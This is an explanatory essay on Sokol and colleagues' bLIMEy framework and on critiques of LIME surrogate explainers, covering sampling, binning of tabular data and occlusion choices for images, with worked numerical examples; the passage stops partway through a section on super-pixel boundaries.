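# Kacper Sokol's critique of LIME and other surrogate explainers: the bLIMEy framework

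## How LIME works and how bLIMEy divides it into parts

bLIMEy, short for "build LIME yourself", is a framework for constructing programs that explain single predictions of machine-learning models. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, presented it at the Workshop on Human-Centric Machine Learning, held at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver in December 2019. The paper has four pages of argument, an appendix of experiments and four authors, all then at the University of Bristol: Kacper Sokol, Alexander Hepburn, Raul Santos-Rodriguez and Peter Flach. It concerns a popular explanation method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). People often treat LIME as if it were the whole family of methods to which it belongs, the four authors argue, when it is only one arrangement of parts that a user could replace. They have no wish to see the family abandoned. They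 call it "of paramount importance" and expect wider use of it once people can fit an explainer to their own task.

Surrogate explainers exist because many trained models are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot make sense of what happens in between. Even a model that scores well on test data may be relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on separately gathered web pages about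 the same two subjects.

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a linear one, that is fitted to imitate the black box and is easier for people to understand. A simple model can rarely imitate a complicated black box everywhere, so LIME fits one near a single input, called the explained instance, where the imitation is more likely to be accurate. A surrogate explainer is the whole procedure, from the input to the finished explanation.

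### LIME on a four-word sentence

A hypothetical sentiment classifier gives the review "not a bad film" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Only the words "not" and "bad" affect its output. Without "not" the probability is 0.10, without "bad" it is 0.40, and without both it is 0.50.

LIME first recodes the sentence as a list with one entry per word, where one means the word is present and zero means it is absent. The full review, "not a bad film", is (1, 1, 1, 1). This list is called the interpretable representation, and it spares the reader the long, unreadable vectors of numbers that the classifier may use to represent words. In the sampling step, LIME creates altered versions of the review by deleting words at random. It picks how many words to keep, then which ones. For example, (0, 1, 1, 1) is "a bad film" and (1, 1, 0, 1) is "not a film".

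The black box predicts a probability for each altered version, and the surrogate model is trained to match these probabilities. The running time depends mostly on how fast the black box makes predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

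Versions close to the original review then get more weight than distant ones, and LIME looks for the linear model g that makes the following sum small:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the instance being explained and f is the black box. The sum runs over all the samples. Each sample has two forms, the altered input z that the black box receives and the same input written as a list of ones and zeros, z′. The black box's probability for the class in question is f(z), and g(z′) is the surrogate model's estimate of it, which adds up the coefficients of the words present. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and the width σ sets how fast. For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.

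LIME adds a penalty Ω(g) to this sum to keep the explanation short. The penalty is zero for a model with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Minimizing the total exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. These coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means the word's presence raises the probability of the class.

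For the four-word review, if each of the sixteen possible versions appears once, the empty sentence has distance 1, and the linear model includes a constant term, the coefficients depend on σ as follows.

| Width σ | "not" | "bad" | "a" and "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (all versions count equally) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Very small (only single deletions count) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

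In the top row "bad" has no influence, and in the bottom row it counts heavily towards a positive review. Both rows are correct. Deleting "bad" from the full review lowers the probability by 0.40, but deleting it from versions that have already lost "not" raises the probability by the same amount, so the two effects cancel over all versions. A reader who sees only one row, and doesn't know that someone chose a width, could easily take it for a fact about the classifier alone.

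### The three modules

Ribeiro and colleagues state that LIME's formula works with other kinds of surrogate model, other measures of error and other penalties, but they leave exploring these to later work. The bLIMEy paper mainly criticises how LIME then reached its users, as a single finished tool. Changing its behaviour often meant editing the source code, so Sokol and colleagues divided the procedure into three modules.

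| Module | Takes in | Passes on | LIME's choice for a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable representation | The explained instance | A list of ones and zeros, and a rule for turning such lists back into inputs | Words present or absent |
| Data sampling | The explained instance, recoded or in its original form | Altered inputs, with the black box's output for each | Random deletion of words |
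| Explanation generation | The samples and outputs | The explanation | Weighting by distance, a limit of K words, a linear model |

Images and text need the first module, since randomly changed pixels or letters would mean nothing to a reader. It is optional for tabular data, where each column may already be something a reader understands, such as an age or a price.

The middle row also involves several decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose how many words to keep, with every number equally likely. The appendix to the bLIMEy paper describes LIME as randomly replacing the 1s with 0s or 1s, which, read literally, means a coin toss for each word. The difference is large for longer texts. With a twenty-word sentence, the first rule keeps eighteen or more words in about one sample in seven, and the second does so in about one in 5,000. The coin toss would give the surrogate model almost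 no evidence about small changes to the sentence, however well the next module weighted the samples.

The paper's abstract calls the modules "algorithmically independent and interoperable". This is true of their code, but the paper acknowledges that each choice can limit what the other modules are able to do. If the sampler works on lists of ones and zeros, every list must correspond to exactly one input, or the program has to invent the missing details before it can query the black box. Deleting words meets this condition, at least for a classifier that ignores word order. Cutting a numerical column into ranges does not, and the paper attributes part of LIME's reported instability to this. If the sampler works on the original columns instead, it needs its own way of staying close to the explained instance, because the recoding no longer keeps it there. In either case, the black box's outputs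 must vary noticeably across the samples, because the surrogate model has nothing to explain if they are all the same.

The last module has its own requirements. The coefficients of a linear model are comparable only if all the features share a scale. Recoding them as ones and zeros guarantees this, so a user who skips that step has to rescale them. The features should also be "reasonably" independent. A surrogate model fitted to probabilities, as LIME's is, explains one class at a time, so it suits the question "Why class A?" better than "Why class A and not B?" For the second question, Sokol and his co-authors suggest looking at other surrogate models, such as decision trees.

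Henin and Le Métayer (2019), in *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods*, had already divided black-box explanation methods into two components, sampling and generation, and used them to build a taxonomy. bLIMEy is narrower, since it covers only surrogate explainers, and more practical, since its parts are meant to be programmed and swapped. It also makes the interpretable representation a separate part. This separates the choice of which pieces of the input an explanation can mention from the choice of which altered inputs the black box receives, two choices that a two-part scheme combines.

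Older surrogates did not include the recoding step. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) imitated a whole neural network with one decision tree, which asks a chain of yes-or-no questions about the original columns. Their algorithm, TREPAN, used the network purely as a black box. On four data sets, trees limited to fifteen questions each gave the same answer as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples, a measure of agreement that Craven and Shavlik called fidelity. LIME imitated the model only around one input and added the recoding, which extended the approach to text and images. TREPAN does not fit bLIMEy's three modules perfectly, because it alternates between sampling and fitting, whereas bLIMEy samples first and then fits. For each new question, TREPAN generates fresh samples that are consistent with the answers further up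 the tree.

In 2019 the bLIMEy authors knew of no surrogate tool except LIME. The 2025 survey *Which LIME should I trust?* lists dozens of LIME variants, many of which change a single part, such as the weighting. It classes bLIMEy as another adaptation of LIME, although bLIMEy's four authors had tried to present LIME as one case of bLIMEy.

### The "no free lunch" argument

Replaceable parts are useful only if no single combination of them works well for everyone. Sokol and colleagues argue that none does, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no method beats every rival on every problem. They add that a user who adapts the explainer to the problem can get the best explanation this family of explainers can produce.

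The no-free-lunch theorem has several versions. In the one that Wolpert (2020) discusses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. In a second version, which *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) takes from a standard textbook, every learning algorithm fails on some task on which another algorithm succeeds. Both versions support the sentence in the bLIMEy paper, but they don't show how often a good default fails on the problems that people actually have.

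It may not fail often, because almost all the problems in Wolpert's average have labels that follow no pattern, and real problems are not like that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, therefore object to citing the theorems in favour of specially tailored methods. They show that the labels of real data sets can be compressed far more than random labels could be. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, and networks designed for pictures still learned patterns from them that held for new examples.

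Wolpert's reading does not justify the default either. Real problems are far from uniform, but that alone doesn't show which algorithm suits them, so someone has to argue for the match. This also applies to a customised explainer, which under the theorem has no advantage over LIME unless the user knows something about the problem and can tell a better explanation from a worse one. The 2019 paper relies on educating users to provide that knowledge, and *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022) later turned the three modules into practical exercises. The 2019 paper leaves measures of explanation quality to future work, but names three aims for them that it calls competing: to approximate the nearest decision boundary, to mimic the black box locally, and to be faithful to it globally. "The best possible explanation" therefore has no fixed meaning until the user has chosen among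 these aims.

A theorem about explanations themselves, from *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022), gives the argument stronger support. It shows, without averaging, that if an explanation fits the black box closely on one neighbourhood (one set of altered inputs), there is always another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any surrogate model of the chosen kind could achieve.

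The film review illustrates the theorem. Because "not" and "bad" act jointly, every linear model is wrong by at least 0.20 on some version of the sentence, so d is 0.20. The surrogate model in the bottom row of the first table matches the black box exactly on the full review and on every version with one word deleted. But for "a film" it gives −0.30, which is not a valid probability, while the black box gives 0.50.

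An explanation therefore needs a stated neighbourhood, which is much of what bLIMEy requires. The theorem does not show that every user needs a different one, because the second neighbourhood in the proof is built around an input chosen to make the explanation fail and may be one that nobody cares about. If the black box is linear, d is zero and the theorem imposes no limit. The theorem also compares explanations within one way of describing the input, so it does not cover the choice of interpretable representation, the module that bLIMEy added.

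There is fairly good evidence that LIME's default works for text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse linear models and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting them to ten words per prediction so that they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for LIME's coefficients when the number of samples is large, and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. These black boxes are easy to explain, and sentences divide easily into words. I expect the default to work less well where the input has no such natural parts, as with a column of numbers that someone must first cut into ranges.

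## Tabular data: how binning and sampling change the explanation

A table of numbers has no ready-made parts like the words of a sentence, so LIME creates them by binning. By default, it splits each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. Sokol and colleagues show how an instance is then encoded, using a simpler example with two columns, x₁ and x₂. The first has three ranges (below 2, 2 to 7, and above 7) and the second has two (below 0, and 0 or more). The explained instance, (4, 2), falls in the middle range of x₁ and the upper range of x₂, so its code is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), with a 1 for each range that contains it.

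LIME then drops the three entries that are zero for the explained instance. The two that remain are "x₁ is between 2 and 7" and "x₂ is at least 0", so the explained instance becomes (1, 1). Any other input gets a one where it shares a range with the explained instance and a zero where it does not. Both (9, 3) and (1, 3) become (0, 1), because the code does not record whether x₁ is above or below its range.

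The first coefficient therefore shows only whether having x₁ between 2 and 7, rather than outside that range, raises or lowers the black box's probability for the chosen class. It doesn't show whether a larger x₁ would raise the probability further, though a reader could easily interpret a positive coefficient that way.

### Whether binning keeps LIME local

If users switch binning off, LIME fits the surrogate model to the original columns, and each coefficient becomes an ordinary slope. Sokol and colleagues object to an experiment that they believe switched binning off by accident. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) compared LIME with their own sampler, which looks for the nearest input that the black box classifies differently and samples around that input instead of around the explained instance.

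Laugel and colleagues tested explanations of random forests, measuring fidelity on points very close to the explained instance. They used AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average fidelity rose from 0.67 with LIME to 0.85 with the new sampler on data about credit-card clients, and from 0.85 to 0.98 on data about tennis matches. Narrowing LIME's distance weighting instead raised fidelity only to 0.70 on the credit-card data and lowered it to 0.83 on the tennis data.

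According to Sokol and colleagues, LIME ran without binning in these tests, so the two methods were not comparable. Laugel and colleagues mention only default settings, but they plot LIME's surrogate models as straight, sloping lines across the original columns. A model fitted to ones and zeros cannot produce such lines, so Sokol and colleagues are probably right. Without binning, only the distance weighting ties the surrogate model to the explained instance, whereas with binning every coefficient refers to the range that contains that instance.

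Binning probably would not have made LIME do well in this comparison. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), which Sokol wrote with Flach, acknowledges that binning before sampling makes LIME's samples more global than local, and relies on distance weighting to counteract this. For each sample, LIME picks a range at random for every column. With ten columns of four ranges each, only about one sample in a million shares all ten ranges with the explained instance, and LIME draws 5,000 samples by default.

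The weighting corrects this only mildly. LIME reduces a sample's weight according to the number of columns in which it falls in a different range from the explained instance. Under the formula and default width given in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a sample with a different range in every column still has about half the weight of one that matches in all of them. Laugel and colleagues mainly complained that features that matter across the whole data set hide those that matter only near the explained instance. This probably also applies to LIME with binning.

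### Turning a range back into a number

The black box needs numbers as its input, so when LIME has sampled a range such as "2 to 7", it draws a number from a normal distribution fitted to the training data in that range and clipped at the edges. Two samples with the same code can therefore get different predictions from the black box.

Sokol and colleagues identify this random draw as the unexplained source of randomness that Yujia Zhang and colleagues had reported in LIME's explanations earlier in 2019. They infer this from how the algorithm works. They report no experiment in the bLIMEy paper that measures how much of the instability comes from the draw and how much from the choice of ranges to sample.

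They propose changing the order of the steps. The explainer first draws numbers for the original columns, passes them to the black box, and bins them afterwards, so it never has to turn a range back into a number. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, repeat the advice and expect it to make explanations less random and more stable. They also correct an error in the 2019 paper, which described binning as a one-to-one correspondence. Binning is many-to-one, so it has no unique inverse.

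Changing the order does not by itself remove any randomness. Drawing 4.6 and then assigning it to the middle range is as random as picking the middle range and then drawing 4.6 from it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, point out that both orders produce the same distribution of samples in the setting they study, where the sampler draws from a normal distribution and the ranges are its quantiles. The practical benefit of the new order is that users can choose a different sampler, including one that stays close to the explained instance. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that only a fixed random seed guarantees identical explanations from two runs.

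The new order also has a drawback, because the sampler itself must now keep the samples local, and binning makes this harder. If every sample near (4, 2) has x₁ between 2 and 7 and x₂ above 0, all of them receive the code (1, 1), and the surrogate model has no variation from which to estimate a coefficient. The sampler must therefore be local enough to describe the neighbourhood, yet wide enough to place some samples outside these ranges, which someone else may have chosen.

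The appendix to the bLIMEy paper compares several samplers on the Iris data set, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The black box was a random forest, and the plots show two features, sepal length and sepal width. Each sampler generated 150 points around the same selected instance. At least two of them had difficulty reaching the nearest boundary between predicted species, and the samples contained far more points from some classes than from others.

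The authors judged the samplers by looking at these plots. They did not calculate scores or fit surrogate models to the samples, so the test shows that the samplers behave differently, but not that any of them produces better explanations. For local sampling, they suggest mixup, which blends pairs of existing data points, or Growing Spheres, the search that Laugel and colleagues used to find the nearest change of class.

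### How the number of samples in each cell changes the coefficients

A new sampler also changes how many samples fall in each cell, meaning each combination of ones and zeros. Sokol and Flach derive the effect for a surrogate model fitted by ordinary least squares, which is LIME without the distance weights and without the limit on the number of features. For two columns and a model with an intercept (a constant term), their result is equivalent to three equations:

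ȳ = θ₀ + p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂

ȳ₁ = θ₀ + θ₁ + q₁θ₂

ȳ₂ = θ₀ + q₂θ₁ + θ₂

Here θ₀ is the intercept, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two coefficients that make up the explanation. The black box's average output is ȳ over all samples, ȳ₁ over samples in the explained instance's x₁ range, and ȳ₂ over samples in its x₂ range. The fractions of all samples in these two groups are p₁ and p₂. The fraction of the first group that also belongs to the second is q₁, and the fraction of the second that also belongs to the first is q₂.

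The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Sokol and Flach. Suppose the black box's average output is 0.5 in cell (0, 0), 0.3 in (1, 0), 0.2 in (0, 1) and 0.9 in (1, 1). With equal numbers of samples in the four cells, the first equation becomes 0.475 = θ₀ + 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ and the second becomes 0.6 = θ₀ + θ₁ + 0.5θ₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.125 = 0.5θ₁, so θ₁ = 0.25. The table shows the effect of changing the counts and, in its last row, the output in one cell.

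| Samples in (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Average output in (0,0) | θ₁, for "x₁ is between 2 and 7" | θ₂, for "x₂ is at least 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1, 1, 10, 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The black box and the bins are the same in the first three rows, yet the first coefficient changes sign. Moving x₁ into its range lowers the output by 0.2 when x₂ is below 0 and raises it by 0.7 when x₂ is at least 0. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for x₁, so it averages the two effects, with weights that depend on the numbers of samples. The third row is arguably the most useful for explaining (4, 2), because most of its samples resemble that instance in x₂.

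If the surrogate model has an intercept, samples in cell (0, 0) affect its coefficients too. Sokol and Flach say these samples can influence only the intercept, since both coefficients are multiplied by zero there. But in the last row of the table, raising the output in that cell from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers θ₁ from 0.25 to 0.05, because a higher intercept leaves less for the coefficients to account for in the other cells. Their formula also contains the average over all samples, including those in cell (0, 0). Without an intercept, the samples in (0, 0) have no effect, and θ₁ is 0.43 whether the output there is 0.5 or 0.9.

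Sokol and Flach conclude from their formula that someone could manipulate an explanation by adding samples in well-chosen places. They describe two ways of binning the same data and show that, for a model without an intercept, six extra points can make the two explanations identical. This would be difficult with LIME's default sampler, which picks every range of a column equally often and independently of the other columns, so the share of samples in each cell varies only by chance. The risk is greater for people who follow bLIMEy's advice and replace the sampler. They should report the number of samples in each cell along with the coefficients.

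### The effect of the number of bins

The default sampler's regularity makes it possible to calculate what LIME's coefficients mean. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, the coefficients settle close to fixed values. When the width is large, so that all samples count equally, the coefficient for column j is

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (E[f(x) | xⱼ in the instance's range] − E[f(x)])

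where p is the number of ranges per column and E stands for the average over LIME's samples. This is the same as the black box's average output inside the range minus its average output outside it. In the first row of the table above, that is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25.

The theorem shows that more sampling reduces the randomness that worried Sokol and colleagues. Noise from drawing numbers within a range averages out as the sample grows, so a user who can run more queries to the black box can reduce it as far as necessary. More samples don't remove the effect of the choice of ranges. Two instances that share all their ranges get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the black box gives them different predictions, while nearly identical instances on either side of a boundary between ranges may get quite different explanations.

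The number of ranges can remove a feature from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a linear black box with ten columns and data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four ranges per column, LIME gave clearly nonzero coefficients, but with five, all ten coefficients were close to zero.

For example, suppose the black box outputs x₁, and x₁ is 1 for the explained instance. With four ranges, this value falls between 0 and 5, where the average output is about 2.5. The averages in the other three ranges are about −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, so the average outside is about −0.83, and the coefficient, which is the difference between the two averages, is about 3.33. With five ranges, the value falls between −2 and 2. The average output is 0 both inside and outside this range, so the coefficient is also 0, even though x₁ is the only feature the black box uses. Running LIME again with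 the same ranges would give the same answer, so a stability test would not detect the problem.

Sokol and Flach object that Garreau and von Luxburg treat LIME as a single end-to-end algorithm and rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a linear black box. This is a fair criticism of *Explaining the Explainer*, the only one of the two papers that Sokol and Flach cite. In that paper, Garreau and von Luxburg defend the linear assumption by arguing that if LIME already works poorly on a linear model, it is likely to do worse on a complicated one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* drops the assumption and requires only that the black box's output is bounded. It also examines the number of bins and the width separately, which is close to the module-by-module analysis that Sokol and Flach call for with bLIMEy.

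### The width of the weighting and newer samplers

The formula for βⱼ assumes a large width. At smaller widths, Garreau and von Luxburg found that some coefficients change sign as the width varies, in an experiment on wine data with binning on. With binning off, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1 when they explained a random forest trained on wine data. Almost all the weight had fallen on the explained instance, and a single point does not determine a slope. The four-word film review avoided this problem at a small width because its samples always included every version with one word deleted.

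Gaudel and colleagues solve the problem by letting the width control the sampling. Their method, S-LIME, draws samples at about the chosen distance from the explained instance and weights them equally. For tabular data it works on the original columns, without bins. They tested it on black boxes whose important features they knew. For a logistic regression trained on the Compas data about criminal defendants, S-LIME found on average 100% of these features, while LIME found 52%. For a decision tree on the same data, S-LIME found 66% and LIME 65%. A tree's output stays constant between its splits, so very local samples all get the same prediction. Gaudel and colleagues advise a larger width or a rule-based surrogate in such cases.

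A more recent method, *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), samples both sides of a decision boundary. It starts from random points close to the explained instance. For each point, it searches for a small change that makes the black box predict another class, then for a small change that restores the original class. The two resulting inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and the surrogate model, a logistic regression, learns from many such pairs. This guarantees the variety in the black box's output that Sokol and colleagues had asked for in a local sampler.

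Khadka and colleagues tested four variants on six data sets with three types of neural network. They measured fidelity with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate model no better than a constant. The best variant averaged 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME, and one of the four variants came first in 16 of the 18 combinations of data set and network. However, the best variant needs access to the network's gradients. The variant that uses only inputs and outputs, as LIME does, averaged 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

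The gain in fidelity is hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lay within a small radius of the explained instance, where it is easier for a simple model to be accurate than across LIME's much wider samples. Laugel and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by scoring all methods on the same points. The improvement in consistency was smaller. When the explained instance was changed slightly, the average overlap between the old and new lists of the five most important features (1 means identical lists) was 0.901 for the variant without gradients and 0.878 for LIME.

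## Images: how the method of hiding a region changes the explanation

With images, LIME does not need the random draw that it needs for tabular data. It divides a picture into super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and records each visible super-pixel as a one and each hidden super-pixel as a zero. In 2019, Sokol and colleagues judged this representation sound because each list of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one picture. But in 2024, Sokol and Flach found that a hidden super-pixel may still be easy to recognise.

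LIME can delete a word from a sentence, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. LIME therefore paints over a super-pixel instead of removing it, which is called occlusion. By default, it fills each super-pixel it hides with the average colour of its pixels.

### Why the average colour may not hide a region

If a super-pixel contains only clear sky, painting over it with its average colour changes very little, because that colour is almost the same blue. The black box's output hardly changes either, so the sky gets a coefficient near zero even if the black box relies on it. The same can happen with the out-of-focus background of a portrait. If a super-pixel is perfectly uniform, a one and a zero in the list produce the same picture, so the exact correspondence that the 2019 paper relied on fails too.

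Small super-pixels make this worse, because pixels that are close together usually have similar colours. When Sokol and Flach painted over every super-pixel of a photo, the result was a mosaic of the original, with finer tiles for 71 super-pixels than for 17. Outlines also remain visible, because the algorithms that create super-pixels often follow the edges of objects.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived a formula that gives the exact effect for a linear black box, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for super-pixel j is

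βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

The sum is over the pixels u in the super-pixel, where λᵤ is the black box's weight for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's original value, and ξ̄ᵤ is its value after painting. The width of LIME's distance weighting makes no difference here.

In an invented example, a patch of snow has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The black box gives each pixel a weight of 0.1.

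| Colour painted over the snow | Coefficient for the snow |
|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.38 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.18 |
| The patch's own average (0.95) | 0.00 |
| White (1) | −0.02 |

When the pixel weights are equal, filling a region with its average colour always gives a coefficient of zero, however large the weights, because differences from an average add up to zero. Black has a similar weakness in dark regions. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with black fill on a handwritten digit, and a super-pixel that was already black got a coefficient of zero even though the linear black box gave its pixels large weights. Each of the four numbers in the table correctly measures the effect of replacing the snow with a particular colour, so users need to know the colour to interpret the coefficient.

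### Testing eleven ways to paint over a region

In an example from Sokol and Flach, a black box assigned a photo an 84% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. They divided the photo into 11 super-pixels and covered all but one. The probability was still 78% when the covered super-pixels were filled with average colours, but it was 56% when each got its own random colour and 15% when all were black. They attribute the 56% to the outlines that remain visible between patches of different colours. Black merges neighbouring patches into one dark area and removes those outlines.

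They then ran a larger test on photos from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The black box was Inception v3, a widely used image network. They divided each photo into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions and covered a growing number of them, from none to all, with 100 random patterns at each step. They compared eleven ways of colouring the covered regions: six fixed colours, the average colour, and four methods of choosing colours at random.

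For each pattern, they squared the change in the probability of the class that the black box had ranked first for the intact photo. A fall from 84% to 78% gives an error of 0.0036, and a fall from 84% to 15% gives 0.48. They took a low error to mean that the paint had failed to hide the region.

The average colour had a lower error than the other ten strategies, and the gap widened as the number of regions rose. The other ten gave nearly the same results. Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid the average colour. They caution that their results "may not generalise" to other images and black boxes, and recommend repeating the test before choosing a colour. Even a colour that generally works well can fail on a particular photo, as white would on their photo of an Eskimo dog in front of snow.

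### Whether a larger drop means better hiding

The probability may also fall because the black box is reacting to the black patches themselves, which make the photo look unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this by blacking out small squares in 10,000 ImageNet photos. Their main black box was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture. As they covered more squares, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, most of its predictions had little to do with the original one. Its predictions also changed quickly when they covered the least relevant squares first.

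Jain and colleagues found similar effects with other solid colours, with super-pixels instead of squares, and with Inception v3, the network that Sokol and Flach used. Lost information does not fully explain these errors, because a ResNet-50 trained on photos with half the squares blacked out changed its predictions much less often. Retraining does not repair explanations of the original network, because the retrained network is a different black box.

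The 15% for the Eskimo dog may therefore reflect distortion as well as lost information. The photo does not show how much each contributed, and neither does the squared error, which does not record which classes gained probability. There is stronger evidence that average colours leave information in the hidden region, since this follows from the formula for linear black boxes and is visible in the mosaics, but that does not mean black is a good replacement.

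Jain and colleagues also tried blurring the hidden squares, which resembles LIME's default of painting regions in their average colours. Blurring distorted the predictions less than solid colours did, but people could still roughly recognise photos that were blurred all over. LIME's default probably has the same advantage and drawback, although Jain and colleagues did not test it directly.

The choice of solid colour also matters, although Sokol and Flach found little difference between the colours' average effects. Jain and colleagues produced LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight different colours, including black, white, red, green and blue. The lists of most important squares for different colours agreed little more than random lists would. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because the researchers estimated a coefficient for each of 196 squares from only 1,000 samples.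 *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a more recent example of distortion, in which covering unimportant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" while a tumour was still visible.

Sokol and Flach suggest inpainting, which fills a hidden region with a plausible background, as an alternative, but consider it difficult to automate. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) automated it in *Inpainting Insights* with a neural network trained to fill gaps in pictures. Their method, LILI, ranked the band-aid as the most important super-pixel in a photo of one, which none of eight rules for choosing a fill colour, including black and the average, did.

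They also compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photos. They cropped each photo to the regions the explanation marked as important, then scored the crop on how small it was and how confidently the black box still recognised it. Lower scores are better, and LILI averaged −1.816 with its best setting, against −1.625 for LIME. This scoring doesn't paint over any part of the photo, so it avoids the distortion that complicates the ablation.

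The improvement is modest compared with the variation between photos, and LILI is slower, taking about 12 seconds per explanation compared with 4.4 for LIME. Its rankings also agreed slightly less from one run to the next, scoring 0.852 against LIME's 0.889, where 1 is perfect agreement. Inpainting can also restore what it is meant to remove. In one photo, the network redrew some rose hips from traces at the edge of the gap, and Lindl and colleagues had to enlarge the gap to prevent this.

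### The wolf and husky study

Sokol and Flach also question the best-known demonstration of LIME on images, from the 2016 paper that introduced the method. LIME's creators deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

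They then showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
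|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations LIME produces when it hides a region by painting it in its average colour. Snow painted this way is off-white and still looks like snow, so LIME could miss the snow's effect on the prediction. They illustrate this with their own photo of an Eskimo dog, but they did not rerun the wolf and husky study.

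By their argument, the snow should have a coefficient near zero, but LIME highlighted it, and the classifier had been built to use it. The classifier used features from an early layer of a neural network, so it may have responded to the texture of real snow, which painting the region a flat colour would remove.

The objection therefore has more force when LIME does not highlight the background. An explanation that does not highlight snow is not good evidence that the black box makes no use of it. Inpainting might not help, because the most plausible replacement for a patch of snow is often more snow.

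### How the boundaries between regions matter

The division into super-pixels affects the explanation even when the replacement colour hides them completely. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a black box that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement colour. If the shape lies inside one super-pixel, the explanation correctly gives that super-pixel a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0.

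If the boundaries split the shape among p super-pixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when the kernel width is large, because the black box outputs 1 only if all p are visible and LIME shows each of them in half of the samples. With four super-pixels, each coefficient is about 1/8. A super-pixel that contains only a tiny corner of the shape gets about the same coefficient as the others. LIME usually highlights only the few largest coefficients, so a feature that is cut into many pieces could be missing from the explanation.

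Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested the choice of regions on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The black box was a ResNet-50, and they always hid regions by painting them black. They compared two standard super-pixel algorithms, Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with rectangles drawn around the text by character-recognition software. They measured stability by how closely the rankings of regions matched across repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings, and fidelity by R².

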